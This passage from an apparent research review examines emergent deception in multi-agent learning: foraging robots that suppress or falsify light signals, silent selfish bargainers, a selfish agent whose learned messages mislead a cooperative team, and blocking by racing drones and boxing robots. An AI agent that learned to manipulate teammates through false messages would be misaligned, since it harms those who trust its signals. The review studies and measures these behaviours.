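When colonies of clones competed against each other, their signals became honest. In 12 of the 20 runs, robots glowed near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight they glowed near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, scoring 260 on average compared with 197, but no run switched to it in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal while the others kept their old response would have sent them the wrong way. The lights also improved foraging among clones selected as individuals and among unrelated robots selected by colony.

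Among unrelated robots selected as individuals, the lights reduced the colony's score. In all 20 runs these robots tended to glow when they were far from the food, yet in 17 they tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues measured this attraction by putting a robot half a metre from a stationary glowing one and checking ten steps later whether it had moved closer.

Robots kept approaching blue light even when rivals showed it in the wrong places. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction evolved before the deception. Early robots glowed at random, but once they could find food they gathered around it, so most of the blue light came from there. Robots that drove towards blue light found food sooner, but rivals could then use this response to lure them away from the food. Consistent with this explanation, robots also evolved to approach blue light in a separate experiment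 that made them glow at random.

The experiment ran in a physics simulation that modelled the tracks, sensors and collisions of a real robot. Floreano and colleagues also copied evolved genomes into real robots and report that these behaved as the simulated ones had, but the signalling counts all come from the simulator.

### Why the robots hid the food instead of lying about it

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked unrelated robots with a slightly larger controller of 33 weights over successive generations. To see what the light revealed by accident, they first made every robot glow at random half the time. After the second generation, blue light was always stronger near the food, and after the ninth, robots reliably approached the light. A crowd of robots flashing at random gave away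 the food's location, even though none of them was signalling in any useful sense.

Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed. At each step they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from most to least blue and noted which one contained the food. If p₁ is the share of steps on which the food was in the bluest quarter, p₂ the share for the next bluest, and so on, then

H = −Σ p_q · ln p_q

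I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

H is the entropy, which reaches its maximum of ln 4 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The index I is 0 when blue light carries no information about the food's direction and 1 when the direction can be inferred from the light with certainty.

When the robots' own controllers operated the lights, the value of I rose to 0.12 by generation 16. It would equal 0.12, for example, if the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. A robot that drove towards the most blue light would then be right about half the time, twice as often as by guessing.

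After that, the information declined steeply until generation 46. The robots glowed less, especially near the food. From generation 53 on, they were less likely to glow at the food than at the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never glowed at the food.

The biggest change was that feeding robots went dark, which suggests that the robots were not mainly evolving to set false lights. One likely reason is that the light was attached to the body, so a robot at the food could only glow there or stay dark. Staying dark helped it immediately because fewer rivals came to push it away. A robot that glowed in an empty corner was not feeding and had no place to defend, so luring others there mainly helped the robots already at the food. Mitri and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it suggests that false signals would be more useful to robots that could send messages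 about distant places.

Whether hiding the food counts as deception depends on the definition. A robot that stays dark near food gives no false signal, though a rival may pass by as if there were no food there. The 2007 robots fit the functional definition better, because they lit up away from the food while others still approached the light.

The signals never disappeared, which Mitri and colleagues attribute to weakening selection against glowing at the food. Glowing there harms a robot only if rivals come. As the light became less informative, the robots became less attracted to it, so glowing at the food did less harm. Meanwhile, mutation flipped an average of between two and three of the 264 bits in each new genome, which kept producing robots that glowed. Eventually, selection against glowing was only strong enough to balance the new mutations.

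The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not decisive. Selection against glowing at the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as the explanation requires, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in just 11 of the 20 runs. Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. As expected, robots then glowed during 8% of their time at the food instead of 12%. But the information conveyed by the light did not fall, because these robots were better at finding food, and a denser crowd with fewer lights was just as easy to find.

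The robots also differed greatly from one another at equilibrium. About 11% glowed for more than half their time at the food. Around a third moved away from blue light, while 36% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Someone who tested only a few robots could easily conclude that the whole population was honest, or that none of it responded to signals.

### How shared interests keep signals honest

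The 2007 experiment compared only clones and strangers. In their 2011 follow-up, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested five levels of relatedness. Each group had eight robots, but only six could fit around the food. They ran 30 populations at each level for 500 generations. The software always selected individuals.

Relatedness here means the chance that a robot seeing a signal is a clone of the robot that sent it. In a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third, 14 of the 56 possible sender–receiver pairs are clones, so relatedness is 0.25. Other mixtures had relatedness of 0.54 and 0.75. Relatedness was 0 in groups of unrelated robots and 1 in groups of clones.

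As relatedness rose, robots glowed more at the food and less at the poison and elsewhere. Mitri and colleagues measured the reliability of the light much as they had in 2009 and found that it rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), as did foraging performance (0.64). Performance improved up to a relatedness of 0.75 but was no better among clones.

For comparison, Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that could not see blue light. Relatedness made no significant difference to these robots' performance, which indicates that the benefit of having relatives came through the light signals. Among unrelated robots, those that couldn't see the signals found more food than those that could.

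The comparison with blind robots is also close to Ward and co-authors' test for intention. Unrelated robots revealed more about the food when no rival could see their lights, so hiding that information evolved because of its effect on others. But this adjustment happened over many generations, and no individual robot checked whether rivals were watching before it turned off its lights.

Kin selection, a theory that the biologist William Hamilton set out in 1964, explains why relatives signal honestly. Suppose that glowing at the food loses a robot c points and gains its groupmates b points between them. A fraction r of that gain goes to copies of the robot's own genome, so the genome for glowing spreads if

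r · b > c

If glowing loses the signaller, say, 10 points and gains the others 30, evolution favours glowing once relatedness, r, exceeds a third. In the arena, both the loss and the gain changed as the robots evolved, and Mitri and colleagues found that reliability rose gradually with relatedness. *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, a selection experiment on the chemical signals of bacteria, similarly found that signalling broke down as relatedness fell.

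Mitri and colleagues also penalized glowing by 0.04 points per step. Reliability and performance depended on relatedness in much the same way as before. This fits the calculation for the dock, where an equal penalty for every robot does not make their displays more reliable.

How much the robots glowed was a poor guide to whether their signals were honest. When glowing carried no penalty, related robots did not glow significantly more or less than unrelated ones. Populations that glowed more found more food in groups of clones, but less in groups of unrelated robots. To find out whether a signal is honest, researchers have to measure what the receiver can learn from it.

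### Bargainers that stop talking

Relatedness is a way of making one robot's success count for another. In reinforcement learning, designers can do the same directly by adding part of another agent's reward to an agent's own. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, describe an agent's reward as

R = α · R_A + β · R_B

where R_A is what the agent itself earns and R_B is what its partner earns. They compared selfish agents (α = 1, β = 0) with prosocial ones (α = β = 1). The number β has roughly the role that relatedness has among the robots.

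Two of their agents, which had no bodies, divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own hidden value for each kind, from 0 to 10. They took turns proposing a split until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if time ran out, neither got anything. The time limit varied at random between four and ten turns because, with a fixed limit, one agent could learn to stall until the last moment and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

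The agents could communicate by making proposals, which were binding because the other agent could accept them, or by sending strings of symbols that had no set meaning and committed them to nothing. These strings are cheap talk in the sense of Crawford and Sobel's theory.

Selfish agents bargained well using proposals. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, agent B first asked for four peppers and two cherries. Agent A, which valued cherries more than B did, asked for three peppers and four cherries. B then lowered its request to four peppers and one cherry. If A accepts, A earns 37 points and B earns 35, for a total of 72, compared with 77 for an ideal split.

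Cheap talk did not help selfish agents. When it was their only channel, they reached 75% of the best joint reward on average, compared with 77% when they could not communicate. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were. Prosocial agents reached 99% with cheap talk and 95% without communication.

Cao and colleagues also trained classifiers to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. The classifiers were right 81% of the time for the prosocial agent that moved second, compared with 20% when the messages were blank, but only 21–25% of the time for selfish agents. The prosocial agents had divided up the work, with the second agent revealing its values and the first working out the split.

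The selfish bargainers' messages were therefore uninformative, but they weren't lies. A lie works only if listeners already respond to a signal, and these agents never developed a shared code that anyone could exploit. The foraging robots had one because their crowding made blue light informative before any of them controlled it strategically. Nothing similar gave the bargainers' symbols a meaning, which probably explains why only the robots' signals could mislead.

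Cao and colleagues suspect that memory might have changed the result. Their agents treated each game as new, so none could punish a partner whose talk did not match its offers. The foraging robots could not recognise one another. Neither experiment tested agents that could build a reputation.

Recognition can also help a selfish agent exploit others without lying. In another experiment, a selfish agent bargained with a community of ten that included five prosocial agents. When it moved first and used only proposals, it obtained 82% of its maximum reward from the prosocial agents. Once each partner had a name tag, it obtained essentially all of that maximum.

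### How much conflict can communication survive?

Other studies of learned cheap talk have had similar results. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* mentions another failure among self-interested agents, in games where short-term selfishness leaves the group worse off. The 2024 survey *Emergent Language* concludes that meaningful communication might emerge when agents cooperate but not when they fully compete.

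*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) modified a game with one sender and one receiver to vary how far the two agents' interests conflicted. With standard learning algorithms, communication emerged when the agents competed only in part, and there was more of it the more their interests overlapped. The study also returned to Cao and colleagues' negotiation game and found that communication emerged there only when both agents benefited from it.

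If an agent reveals how much it wants the peppers, a prosocial partner has a reason to hand them over, but a selfish partner has a reason to demand more in return. This helps explain why the selfish bargainers stayed silent.

The results from the robots with lights are consistent with this. Performance rose as relatedness increased from 0 to 0.25, so signals can be useful even when interests overlap only a little. Unrelated robots also signalled usefully when the software selected whole colonies, which made each robot's prospects depend on the group's score. A designer who wants robots to signal honestly could try rewarding them as a group, although this may be impossible when the robots belong to competing companies.

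Researchers can easily overestimate how much agents have learned to communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages revealed what they would do next but had no effect on the other agents. Being able to decode messages with a classifier therefore does not show that the listener uses them.

### One selfish agent in a trusting team

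In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team of agents that learned its own way of communicating. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward. They kept the other agents' policies fixed, so those agents still responded to its messages as if they came from a cooperative teammate.

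The agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its surroundings. A neural network turned each agent's view into a list of numbers, which the agent sent to any others within range. Each agent combined the messages it received, passed information on, and used the result to choose its move.

Blumenkamp and Prorok tested agents on three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explored a map, and an agent earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. The split version of this task rewarded only cells in the right-hand half of the map. In the path-planning task, each of 16 agents had to reach its own goal and earned a reward for every step it spent there. Only one agent could occupy a cell at a time, so agents could block one another.

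The way the selfish agent learned is important for interpreting the result. Ordinary policy-gradient training adjusts only the probabilities of an agent's own actions. Blumenkamp and Prorok instead updated the selfish agent, n, in the direction

E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ) · Aₙ]

Here Aₙ is how much better agent n did than expected, and πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability agent j gave to the action it took. The sum runs over every agent in the team, but the update changes only n's parameters. Those parameters can affect a teammate's action only through n's messages. If a message made a teammate turn away from an unexplored area, and n then did better than expected, the update made such messages more likely.

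The manipulation was emergent, since no reward term directly rewarded lying. But the learning algorithm calculated how each change to a message would alter the teammates' choices, which requires access to their neural networks during training. A robot that meets unfamiliar robots in a warehouse would have to find effective lies by trial and error, or practise on copies of them.

The average scores per agent were as follows.

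| Task | Selfish agent cannot send | Selfish agent sends, team fixed | Selfish agent sends, team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | selfish 45.5, teammates 58.6 | selfish 103.7, teammates 45.6 | selfish 32.9, teammates 60.8 |
| Split coverage | selfish 27.6, teammates 47.5 | selfish 90.9, teammates 34.8 | selfish 10.4, teammates 50.8 |
| Path planning | selfish 17.8, teammates 28.0 | selfish 37.7, teammates 8.9 | selfish 5.6, teammates 27.1 |

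Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's score in coverage and path planning, and more than tripled it in split coverage. The path planning comparison is less certain because the agent's scores varied a great deal between episodes.

In the coverage task, manipulation mostly moved reward from one agent to another. The six agents' scores added up to about 339 when the selfish agent could not send messages and 332 when it could. Manipulation was much more destructive in path planning, where the selfish agent gained about 20 points and each of its 15 teammates lost about 19. A single self-interested agent can evidently make others lose far more than it gains, even though it is not rewarded for harming them.

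Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages, using only messages from cooperative agents. It recovered roughly what the cooperative agents saw, but produced a false picture from the selfish agent's messages. That result alone could mean only that the selfish agent used a different code. But the interpreter approximates how teammates would read the messages, and the teammates' internal estimates of which areas the team had covered also became wrong. Together with the changes in their scores, this is good evidence of functional deception.

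The deception depended on competition. When Blumenkamp and Prorok physically separated the selfish agent from the others, so that it no longer competed with them for the same cells, its messages did not affect performance.

The evidence comes from a grid world, where a misled agent loses a few moves. Real robots that acted on a false map might also collide or run out of battery. But they might notice the deception sooner, because the message could conflict with what their own cameras showed.

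### Do listeners learn to ignore false signals?

Misled teammates generally recover if they keep learning. When Blumenkamp and Prorok resumed the team's training with the selfish agent present, the teammates recovered most of their losses in all three tasks, and the selfish agent ended up worse off than when it could not send messages. The team may have learned how reliable the selfish agent's messages were and used them against it, or it may simply have learned to compete better. The scores alone do not distinguish these explanations.

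The evolving robots also came to rely less on the signals, but more slowly and less completely. In the 2009 experiment, their attraction to blue light rose for 36 generations and then fell until about generation 200. It settled at 0.06 on a scale where 1 means that robots always approach the light, compared with 0.2 when the lights flashed at random. Mitri and colleagues found that the light still contained some information about the food, so the robots had little to gain from ignoring it completely.

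Neither experiment shows whether a liar with many ways to signal could keep misleading listeners that adapt to it over a longer period. The evolving robots adapted to one another continuously, but with only 33 weights and no memory of individuals, they had few ways to lie. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent had a much richer channel, but they left training both sides together to future work. With such training, the liar might find a new code each time the team learned to discount the old one.

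Teams that have trained only with cooperative partners are likely to be the easiest to fool. Chelărescu raises a similar concern about agents that can give one another rewards. Most research on them assumes that the agents are much alike and leaves open what a competitor could do with the same power. If a company trains a fleet of robots only with one another and fixes their policies before delivery, the fleet is like Blumenkamp and Prorok's team before retraining. The robots can trust messages from one another, but they have had no chance to learn that a message in their own code might be false.

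## Do agents learn to feint, block and outmanoeuvre rivals with their bodies?

Trained agents have learned to block one another in simulated physics and, more recently, with real drones. Blocking works even when the blocked robot recognises the tactic, because it can't ignore a rival parked in a doorway as it could a light or radio message it distrusts. A feint, however, works only as long as the rival misreads it. Researchers have also described agents that "fool" their opponents, but the evidence that any opponent was misled is much weaker than the evidence for blocking.

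### Sumo, landmarks and hide-and-seek

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built four one-on-one games for simulated bodies that have mass and can fall over. One body was a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints, the other a humanoid with 17. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. Both lose 1,000 in a draw, so neither can gain by avoiding the fight. In a penalty shoot-out, a kicker tries to get a ball past a defender. If the defender keeps the ball out, it gets 1,000 points, plus 500 if it touched the ball and another 500 if it is still standing at the end.

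An agent that cannot yet walk will almost never win such a game by moving at random. Bansal and colleagues therefore rewarded basic skills, such as standing up and moving towards the goal. They phased this reward out over the first 10–15% of training, and then rewarded only the result of the contest. They also trained each agent against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. When agents trained against the newest version instead, one tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered.

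The agents learned to run, block, duck and tackle, and Bansal and colleagues also list "fooling opponents" among the learned skills. In one of the four games, an agent's whole task was to stop its opponent from reaching the far side, so the designers rewarded blocking. They did not reward fooling an opponent, so a feint in the shoot-out would be emergent in the strict sense. But if a kicker scores while the defender leans the wrong way, it may have feinted, or it may simply have kicked towards the open side.

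A task called "physical deception" appeared in the same year, in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). The agents move around a flat plane with several landmarks. A team knows which landmark is the target. A lone adversary also wants to reach it, but has to work out which one it is by watching the team. *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses the same task, describes the team's reward in terms of two distances:

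reward = (adversary's distance from the target) − (nearest team member's distance from the target)

If two landmarks are 2 metres apart and both members of a two-agent team go to the target, the adversary follows them there and the team earns 0. If one member goes to each landmark, the team still has someone at the target, so it loses nothing. The adversary has to guess and ends up 1 metre from the target on average, which earns the team 1. Trained teams learn to spread out and cover all the landmarks.

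This is weak evidence of emergent deception. The adversary stays away from the target only if it doesn't know where the target is, so rewarding the team for keeping it away is nearly the same as rewarding the team for keeping it ignorant. The team also makes its movements uninformative rather than misleading, like the agent that Lewis and Miller trained to hide its destination.

Hide-and-seek produced a much longer contest of tactics. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Kanitscheider, Markov and colleagues put two teams in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps and rewarded them only for hiding or seeking. They found six phases of strategy, each forcing the opposing team to adapt. For example, hiders learned to build shelters out of several boxes, which led seekers to discover that they could use ramps to get over obstacles.

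A shelter built from furniture blocks the seekers, even though they can see it, until they find a way over. The experiment therefore shows that competition alone can produce a series of physical obstructions and ways to overcome them, but none of these steps requires an agent to hold a false belief.

### When is a feint worth making?

A feint takes time, and whether it is worth it depends on how the rival decides where to go. Suppose robot A can move sideways at 1 metre per second. Robot B guards the dock, sees A's movements 0.2 seconds late, and is quick enough to reach any spot it aims for. B could follow A by aiming for the place where it last saw A, or it could predict where A will be by adding another half-second of A's last observed movement to that position.

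A can dash straight to the right, or swing left for half a second and then cut right. The table shows where B ends up, which for the swing means B's position when B first sees A turn.

| | B follows | B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A dashes right | 0.2 m behind A | 0.3 m ahead of A, in its way |
| A swings left, then cuts right | 0.2 m behind A | 0.7 m behind A |

A feint helps A only if B has learned to predict A's movements and still relies on the first half-second of a movement to do so. Against such a rival, the straight dash fails, but the swing opens a gap of 0.7 metres. If B follows instead of predicting, the swing gains nothing and A wastes a second getting back to where it started. If B keeps learning, it will come to discount the swing, much as rivals in the dock game learned to challenge displays once bluffs became common.

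When looking for learned feints, it helps to know whether the rivals predict one another at all. Blocking doesn't depend on prediction, because a robot standing in a narrow gap stops a rival whether or not the rival predicts its movements.

### Drones that race for the lead

Pairs of drones provide the first well-documented case of learned blocking in fast flight. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two policies against each other in simulation, then flew them on real 32-gram drones without further training. Each policy sets its drone's thrust and rate of rotation based on the drone's velocity and orientation, the positions of the next two gates, and the opponent's relative position and velocity. A motion-capture system in the flight hall supplied the measurements.

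The rewards were as follows.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while in the lead | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while in the lead | 50 |
| Crashing out of the race | −2 |
| Each time step in contact with something | −0.1 |

The reward also included a small penalty for rotating fast, but no term for speed, overtaking or blocking. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110 points from gates and the lap bonus, compared with 30 for a drone that trails. Although the designers never asked for it, this reward gives a drone an incentive to force its rival into a gate frame. The drone loses nothing if it stays clear itself, and the rival's crash secures the lead for the rest of the race.

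Pasumarti and colleagues compared this scheme with three others. Most earlier work on racing drones had used a "progress" reward, which at every step pays the distance by which the drone has closed on the next gate:

progress = (previous distance to the gate) − (current distance to the gate)

They trained one policy alone on the progress reward and another alone on the rewards in the table. Two more policies trained with an opponent. One used the progress reward plus a bonus for gaining ground on that opponent, and the other, their own, used the rewards in the table. A progress reward penalises every movement away from the gate, including a detour around an obstacle or a swerve across a rival's path. The policy that trained alone on this reward never finished a race on a track with obstacles.

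In simulation, every pair of policies raced 50 times on each of four track layouts. The policy trained by competition won 91% of its races on average. Against the policy trained alone on progress, it won all 50 races on a figure-of-eight track without obstacles and 42 of 50 on a larger one. Its lowest win rates were 62% and 66%, against the other two policies on the figure-of-eight. It often lost those races because the rival flew into it or behaved erratically. One of those two policies used the same rewards and differed only in having trained alone, so training against an opponent accounts for much of the advantage.

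The policy also flew more slowly once its rival had crashed, when its lead was guaranteed and there was no longer any reason to take risks. It averaged 5.9 metres per second and passed the last gate at 8.3 while the rival was still flying, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 after the crash.

The evidence for blocking is one manoeuvre from a real race. A drone with a slight lead flew wide as it entered a gate, forcing the drone behind it to the outside and into the gate frame. Pasumarti and colleagues compare this with the visibly safer path flown when the opponent had already crashed, but they do not count how often such blocks occurred.

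Their comparison shows that the path changed when a rival was present, but speed could explain the change instead of blocking. The policy flies faster against a live opponent, and a faster drone may need a wider turn. Replaying the same approach in a simulator with the rival on the other side could distinguish the two explanations. The leader would be blocking if it moved across to that side, but if it flew the same wide line, the cause would be its speed.

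Even if the manoeuvre was a deliberate block in this sense, it was not a feint. The trailing drone hit the frame because the leader occupied the space it needed, and nothing suggests that it had expected the leader to go elsewhere.

Each pairing also had only three hardware races. On the larger track, the policy trained by competition won two races against the policy trained alone on progress, and the third ended in a collision. On the figure-of-eight track, it drew all three races against the policy trained with the overtaking bonus, although that rival flew badly on real drones and lost to every other opponent. Twice, the better drone crashed while clearly ahead. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these crashes to opponent behaviour not seen in training, so a rival can spoil a learned policy's race through unfamiliar behaviour, without using any recognisable tactic.

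### Why some drones block and others give way

Learning robots had competed on real hardware before the drone races in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026). The paper mentions the two-legged football robots of Haarnoja and colleagues (2024) and races between model cars, but points out that earlier systems either moved slowly, with little at stake in a collision, or involved only two players. Its drones flew in groups of up to four, at up to 22 metres per second, around a 75-metre indoor circuit with seven gates.

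One of their opponents was Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss drone-racing champion. In five one-on-one races, the learned policy completed 100% of the course and Schaepper 53% on average. These figures are the share of the three laps flown before crashing, so they measure safety and don't directly measure winning, although the policy also finished ahead of him. Schaepper completed every trial when he flew alone. With three autonomous drones in the race, the policy completed 92% and he 58%.

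Geles and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for Schaepper's mistakes than pressure from the drones. He usually trailed and took growing risks to catch up, which often ended with him hitting a gate or losing control. He said that falling behind early pushes a pilot into riskier lines. He made mid-air contact with a drone only once in the one-on-one races, and never in the races against three. He was also steering by video from his own drone, while the policies received the exact position and velocity of every competitor from motion capture.

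The rewards differed from those of Pasumarti and colleagues. Geles and colleagues paid for progress towards the next gate, added a little for a higher place in the race, and subtracted a penalty for flying close to another drone. The penalty applies when the nearest opponent is less than 20 centimetres away, and at each time step it equals

(λ · speed + 1) · e^(−7d)

Here d is the gap before a collision, in units of 10 centimetres, and λ is the proximity coefficient, set to 0.01. At 20 metres per second, a drone loses about 0.04 reward per step when it is 5 centimetres from a collision, and about 0.6 when it is 1 centimetre away. A drone flying straight at the gate at that speed earns about 0.4 per step for its progress, if each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, as it did on the real drones. Being first instead of last in a field of four adds only 0.0075.

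The coefficient λ makes the penalty for near misses and collisions grow with a drone's speed. Geles and colleagues found that raising λ made flight slower and safer, while lowering it made flight faster but led to more crashes. With the value they chose, drones completed over 89% of the course in four-drone races against copies of themselves.

Geles and colleagues say that their drones learned to block opponents, and to yield when overtaking would be unsafe, without anyone programming these behaviours. No reward term was specifically for blocking or yielding, but the designers penalised both closeness and collisions, which gave the drones most of their incentive to yield. The only incentive to block was the tiny bonus for race position. The results cover crashes, lap times and finishing positions, not blocks or yields, so they support the claim about avoiding collisions much better than the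 claim about blocking.

The drones' behaviour in the two studies is consistent with their rewards. In one, leading earned 80 points a lap and crashing out lost 2 points directly, and a leading drone squeezed its rival into a gate. In the other, position earned very little and near misses were heavily penalised, and the drones kept their distance. The studies also differed in tracks, speeds and numbers of drones, so this comparison can't show that the rewards caused the difference in behaviour. It does suggest that designers can partly choose whether competing drones obstruct each other or keep their distance.

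Geles and colleagues found the same trade-off in 64,000 simulated races between four drones, covering 1,000 combinations of opponents with 64 starting grids each. Policies that had trained alone flew the fastest laps, at 4.93 seconds, and took the largest share of first places, but they crashed in most of their races. The policy that the researchers favoured averaged 4.96 seconds and completed more of its races than any other. The researchers concede that the policies trained alone might be the better choice if only first place counted.

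### Why drones that trained together crashed into their own copies

Much of the favoured policy's safety came from the opponents it trained against. In the training method, which Geles and colleagues call league play, an opponent was an earlier version of the learning policy three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, it came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, four of which had trained alone and never learned to look out for other agents.

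Geles and colleagues compared this with training four separate policies together in the same races. Those policies hardly ever collided with one another. But when they filled a race with copies of one policy, it completed only about 60% of the course.

The reason is that the four had divided up the track. Suppose four delivery robots train together in a wide corridor, and each settles into its own lane. Each may have learned only to keep to its lane, even though the lack of collisions makes it look as if they have learned to give way. Four copies of the left-lane robot would all steer for the same strip of floor.

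Policies that had trained alone did even worse. In a field of four copies, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time because they all chose the same fastest line. Drones from league play completed about 90% of the course in fields of four, but 56% in fields of eight, twice as many drones as they had trained with. Averaged across all field sizes, 23% of league-play drones crashed, compared with 78% of those trained alone.

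A swerve that looks like a response to a rival may be a habit that happened to suit one set of training partners. Habit and tactic look alike if a researcher only watches the agent race against those partners. Racing the agent against copies of itself and against unfamiliar opponents is an easy way to expose such habits.

Geles and colleagues also looked for signs of anticipation in their policy. During training, a second network learned to estimate how much reward a drone could expect in a given situation. The researchers took a moment from a real race, kept the opponents where they were, and used this network to estimate the reward the drone could expect at other positions. The estimates were low close to the opponents and also in the space ahead of them, where they were about to be.

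So the drones do predict their rivals' paths, which would make them vulnerable to a feint. One drone could tilt left, wait for the drone behind to give up the left side, and then go right. Nobody has reported this. One likely reason is the lost time, since a swerve that wastes a tenth of a second at 20 metres per second loses 2 metres. Geles and colleagues recorded several real overtakes, but say they were infrequent because all the drones already fly close to the fastest possible line.

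### Humanoid robots that box

Human boxers often feint. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train boxing policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They then ran the policies on two real G1 robots.

Self-play alone failed badly when the policy set the 29 joint angles directly. Most combinations of joint angles make a humanoid fall over, so the agents rarely stayed upright long enough to discover a useful punch. Yin and colleagues solved this by teaching the robot to move before it learned to fight.

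Yin and colleagues recorded professional boxers in motion-capture suits and doubled the recordings by mirroring left and right, which gave about 30 minutes of movement. They trained a policy to imitate these recordings, then compressed its skills into 32 numbers, where any combination of values produces a plausible boxing movement. A second policy chose tactics by setting these numbers, and a fixed network translated them into joint angles.

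Next, the robot practised hitting an opponent that stood still before self-play began. In self-play, each agent learned the best reply it could find to its opponent's mixture of current and past behaviour. A second network learned the average of the agent's own best replies over time. This averaging damps the cycles that self-play tends to produce. Yin and colleagues report such cycles in plain self-play against the latest opponent.

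A robot loses when any part of it other than a foot touches the ground. The full system's win rates in simulation were as follows:

| Opponent | Full system's win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-play against randomly chosen past opponents | 68.5% |
| Self-play against the latest opponent | 76.2% |
| Trained against one fixed opponent | 84.5% |
| Trained only on an opponent that stands still | 95.4% |
| Self-play without that practice | 98.5% |
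| Self-play that sets joint angles directly | 100% |
| The same, with a reward for moving like the boxers | 92.5% |

The version that set joint angles directly landed 14% of its punches, compared with 69% for the full system. Adding a reward for moving like the recorded boxers raised the 14% to 29%. The human recordings therefore improved far more than the robot's style, since without them there was hardly any boxing in which tactics could emerge.

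Yin and colleagues averaged these win rates over 20 rounds of 4,096 simultaneous bouts. In an earlier preprint, also titled *RoboStriker*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) give nearly all the same percentages but describe them as averages over 20 bouts. Twenty single bouts could produce only multiples of 5%, so the later description is presumably correct.

Yin and colleagues describe the real robots' manoeuvres as stable, with plenty of contact, but give no win rates or punch counts for the hardware, so the tactical results all come from simulation.

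### Did the boxers learn to feint?

Yin and colleagues report slips, in which a boxer moves its head or body out of the way of a punch, and counters, which are punches thrown in reply. They identified these tactics by looking at images from the simulation, and they did not measure feints.

A feint-like movement in this system would be hard to interpret because it could come from the human recordings. Professional boxers feint by habit, and part of the robot's reward depended on moving as they did. A robot that twitches a shoulder before punching may be copying the boxers rather than using a feint it learned would work against an opponent.

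The reward could also explain the feint-like movements. According to the preprint, the robot earned points for moving a fist quickly towards the opponent's torso, and earned more the closer the fist was, whether or not the punch landed. The designers added this to discourage passive play, but it also rewards a fast punch that stops short, which looks like a feint. The robot could learn such movements even if its opponent never reacted to them.

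The opponent's limited observations are a further problem. As the preprint describes it, each policy received measurements of its own body and the positions of both robots' fists relative to the other's torso, but not the speed or past positions of its rival's fists. A robot could still learn that a raised fist often means a punch is coming. But it had much less to predict from than the drones of Geles and colleagues, which observed their rivals' velocity and had a memory of recent moments. It was closer to the B that follows than to the B that predicts, so a feint would gain little against it.

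The robots may still have feinted, but the slips and counters are more believable as learned tactics, because a robot lost points for taking a hard punch and gained many for landing one. The robots probably copied the form of these moves from the boxers, while knowing when to use them may have emerged from self-play.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure learned feints in embodied agents, although one may exist under another name. To measure a feint, researchers would have to show that the rival reacted to the false start of a movement and that the agent gained from that reaction. They could replay the moment with the false start removed or hidden from the rival. If the agent did just as well, the false start was not working as a feint.

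### What has worked on real machines

Evasion is the best-supported behaviour on hardware. In the races of Geles and colleagues, drones trained entirely in simulation raced four at a time and flew most of the course without hitting one another, and the researchers counted the crashes. Overtaking has the next-strongest evidence, with several cases in real races and one that the researchers traced in detail. The evidence for learned blocking is a single manoeuvre, clearly pictured by Pasumarti and colleagues. The picture cannot show how common the tactic was, and the leader may have been merely flying fast. The boxing robots show that policies trained in physical contests can run on humanoids, but nobody has counted their tactics outside the simulator.

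All of these behaviours can succeed whatever the rival believes. No one has yet shown a real robot gaining an advantage because a rival expected one movement and got another. This may be due more to the contests than to the learning methods. Racing drones lose ground whenever they leave the fastest line, and the boxing robots had little information from which to predict a punch. A penalty shoot-out between two robots might be a better test, because a goalkeeper that waits to see where the ball is going may be too late to stop it. It would have to predict the shot from the kicker's movements, and the kicker could learn to exploit those predictions.

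## Do agents learn to intimidate?

Intimidation works when a rival expects harm and gives way before it happens. A drone that squeezes a rival into a gate frame, by contrast, gains an advantage regardless of what the rival expects. In abstract games and grid worlds, some learning agents have come to press on and others to give way, with no reward for either role. It is less clear what the yielding agents respond to. In the best-studied case, they cannot see what a rival is doing, so they respond to the identity of one that has hurt them before.

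### A pecking order among six learners

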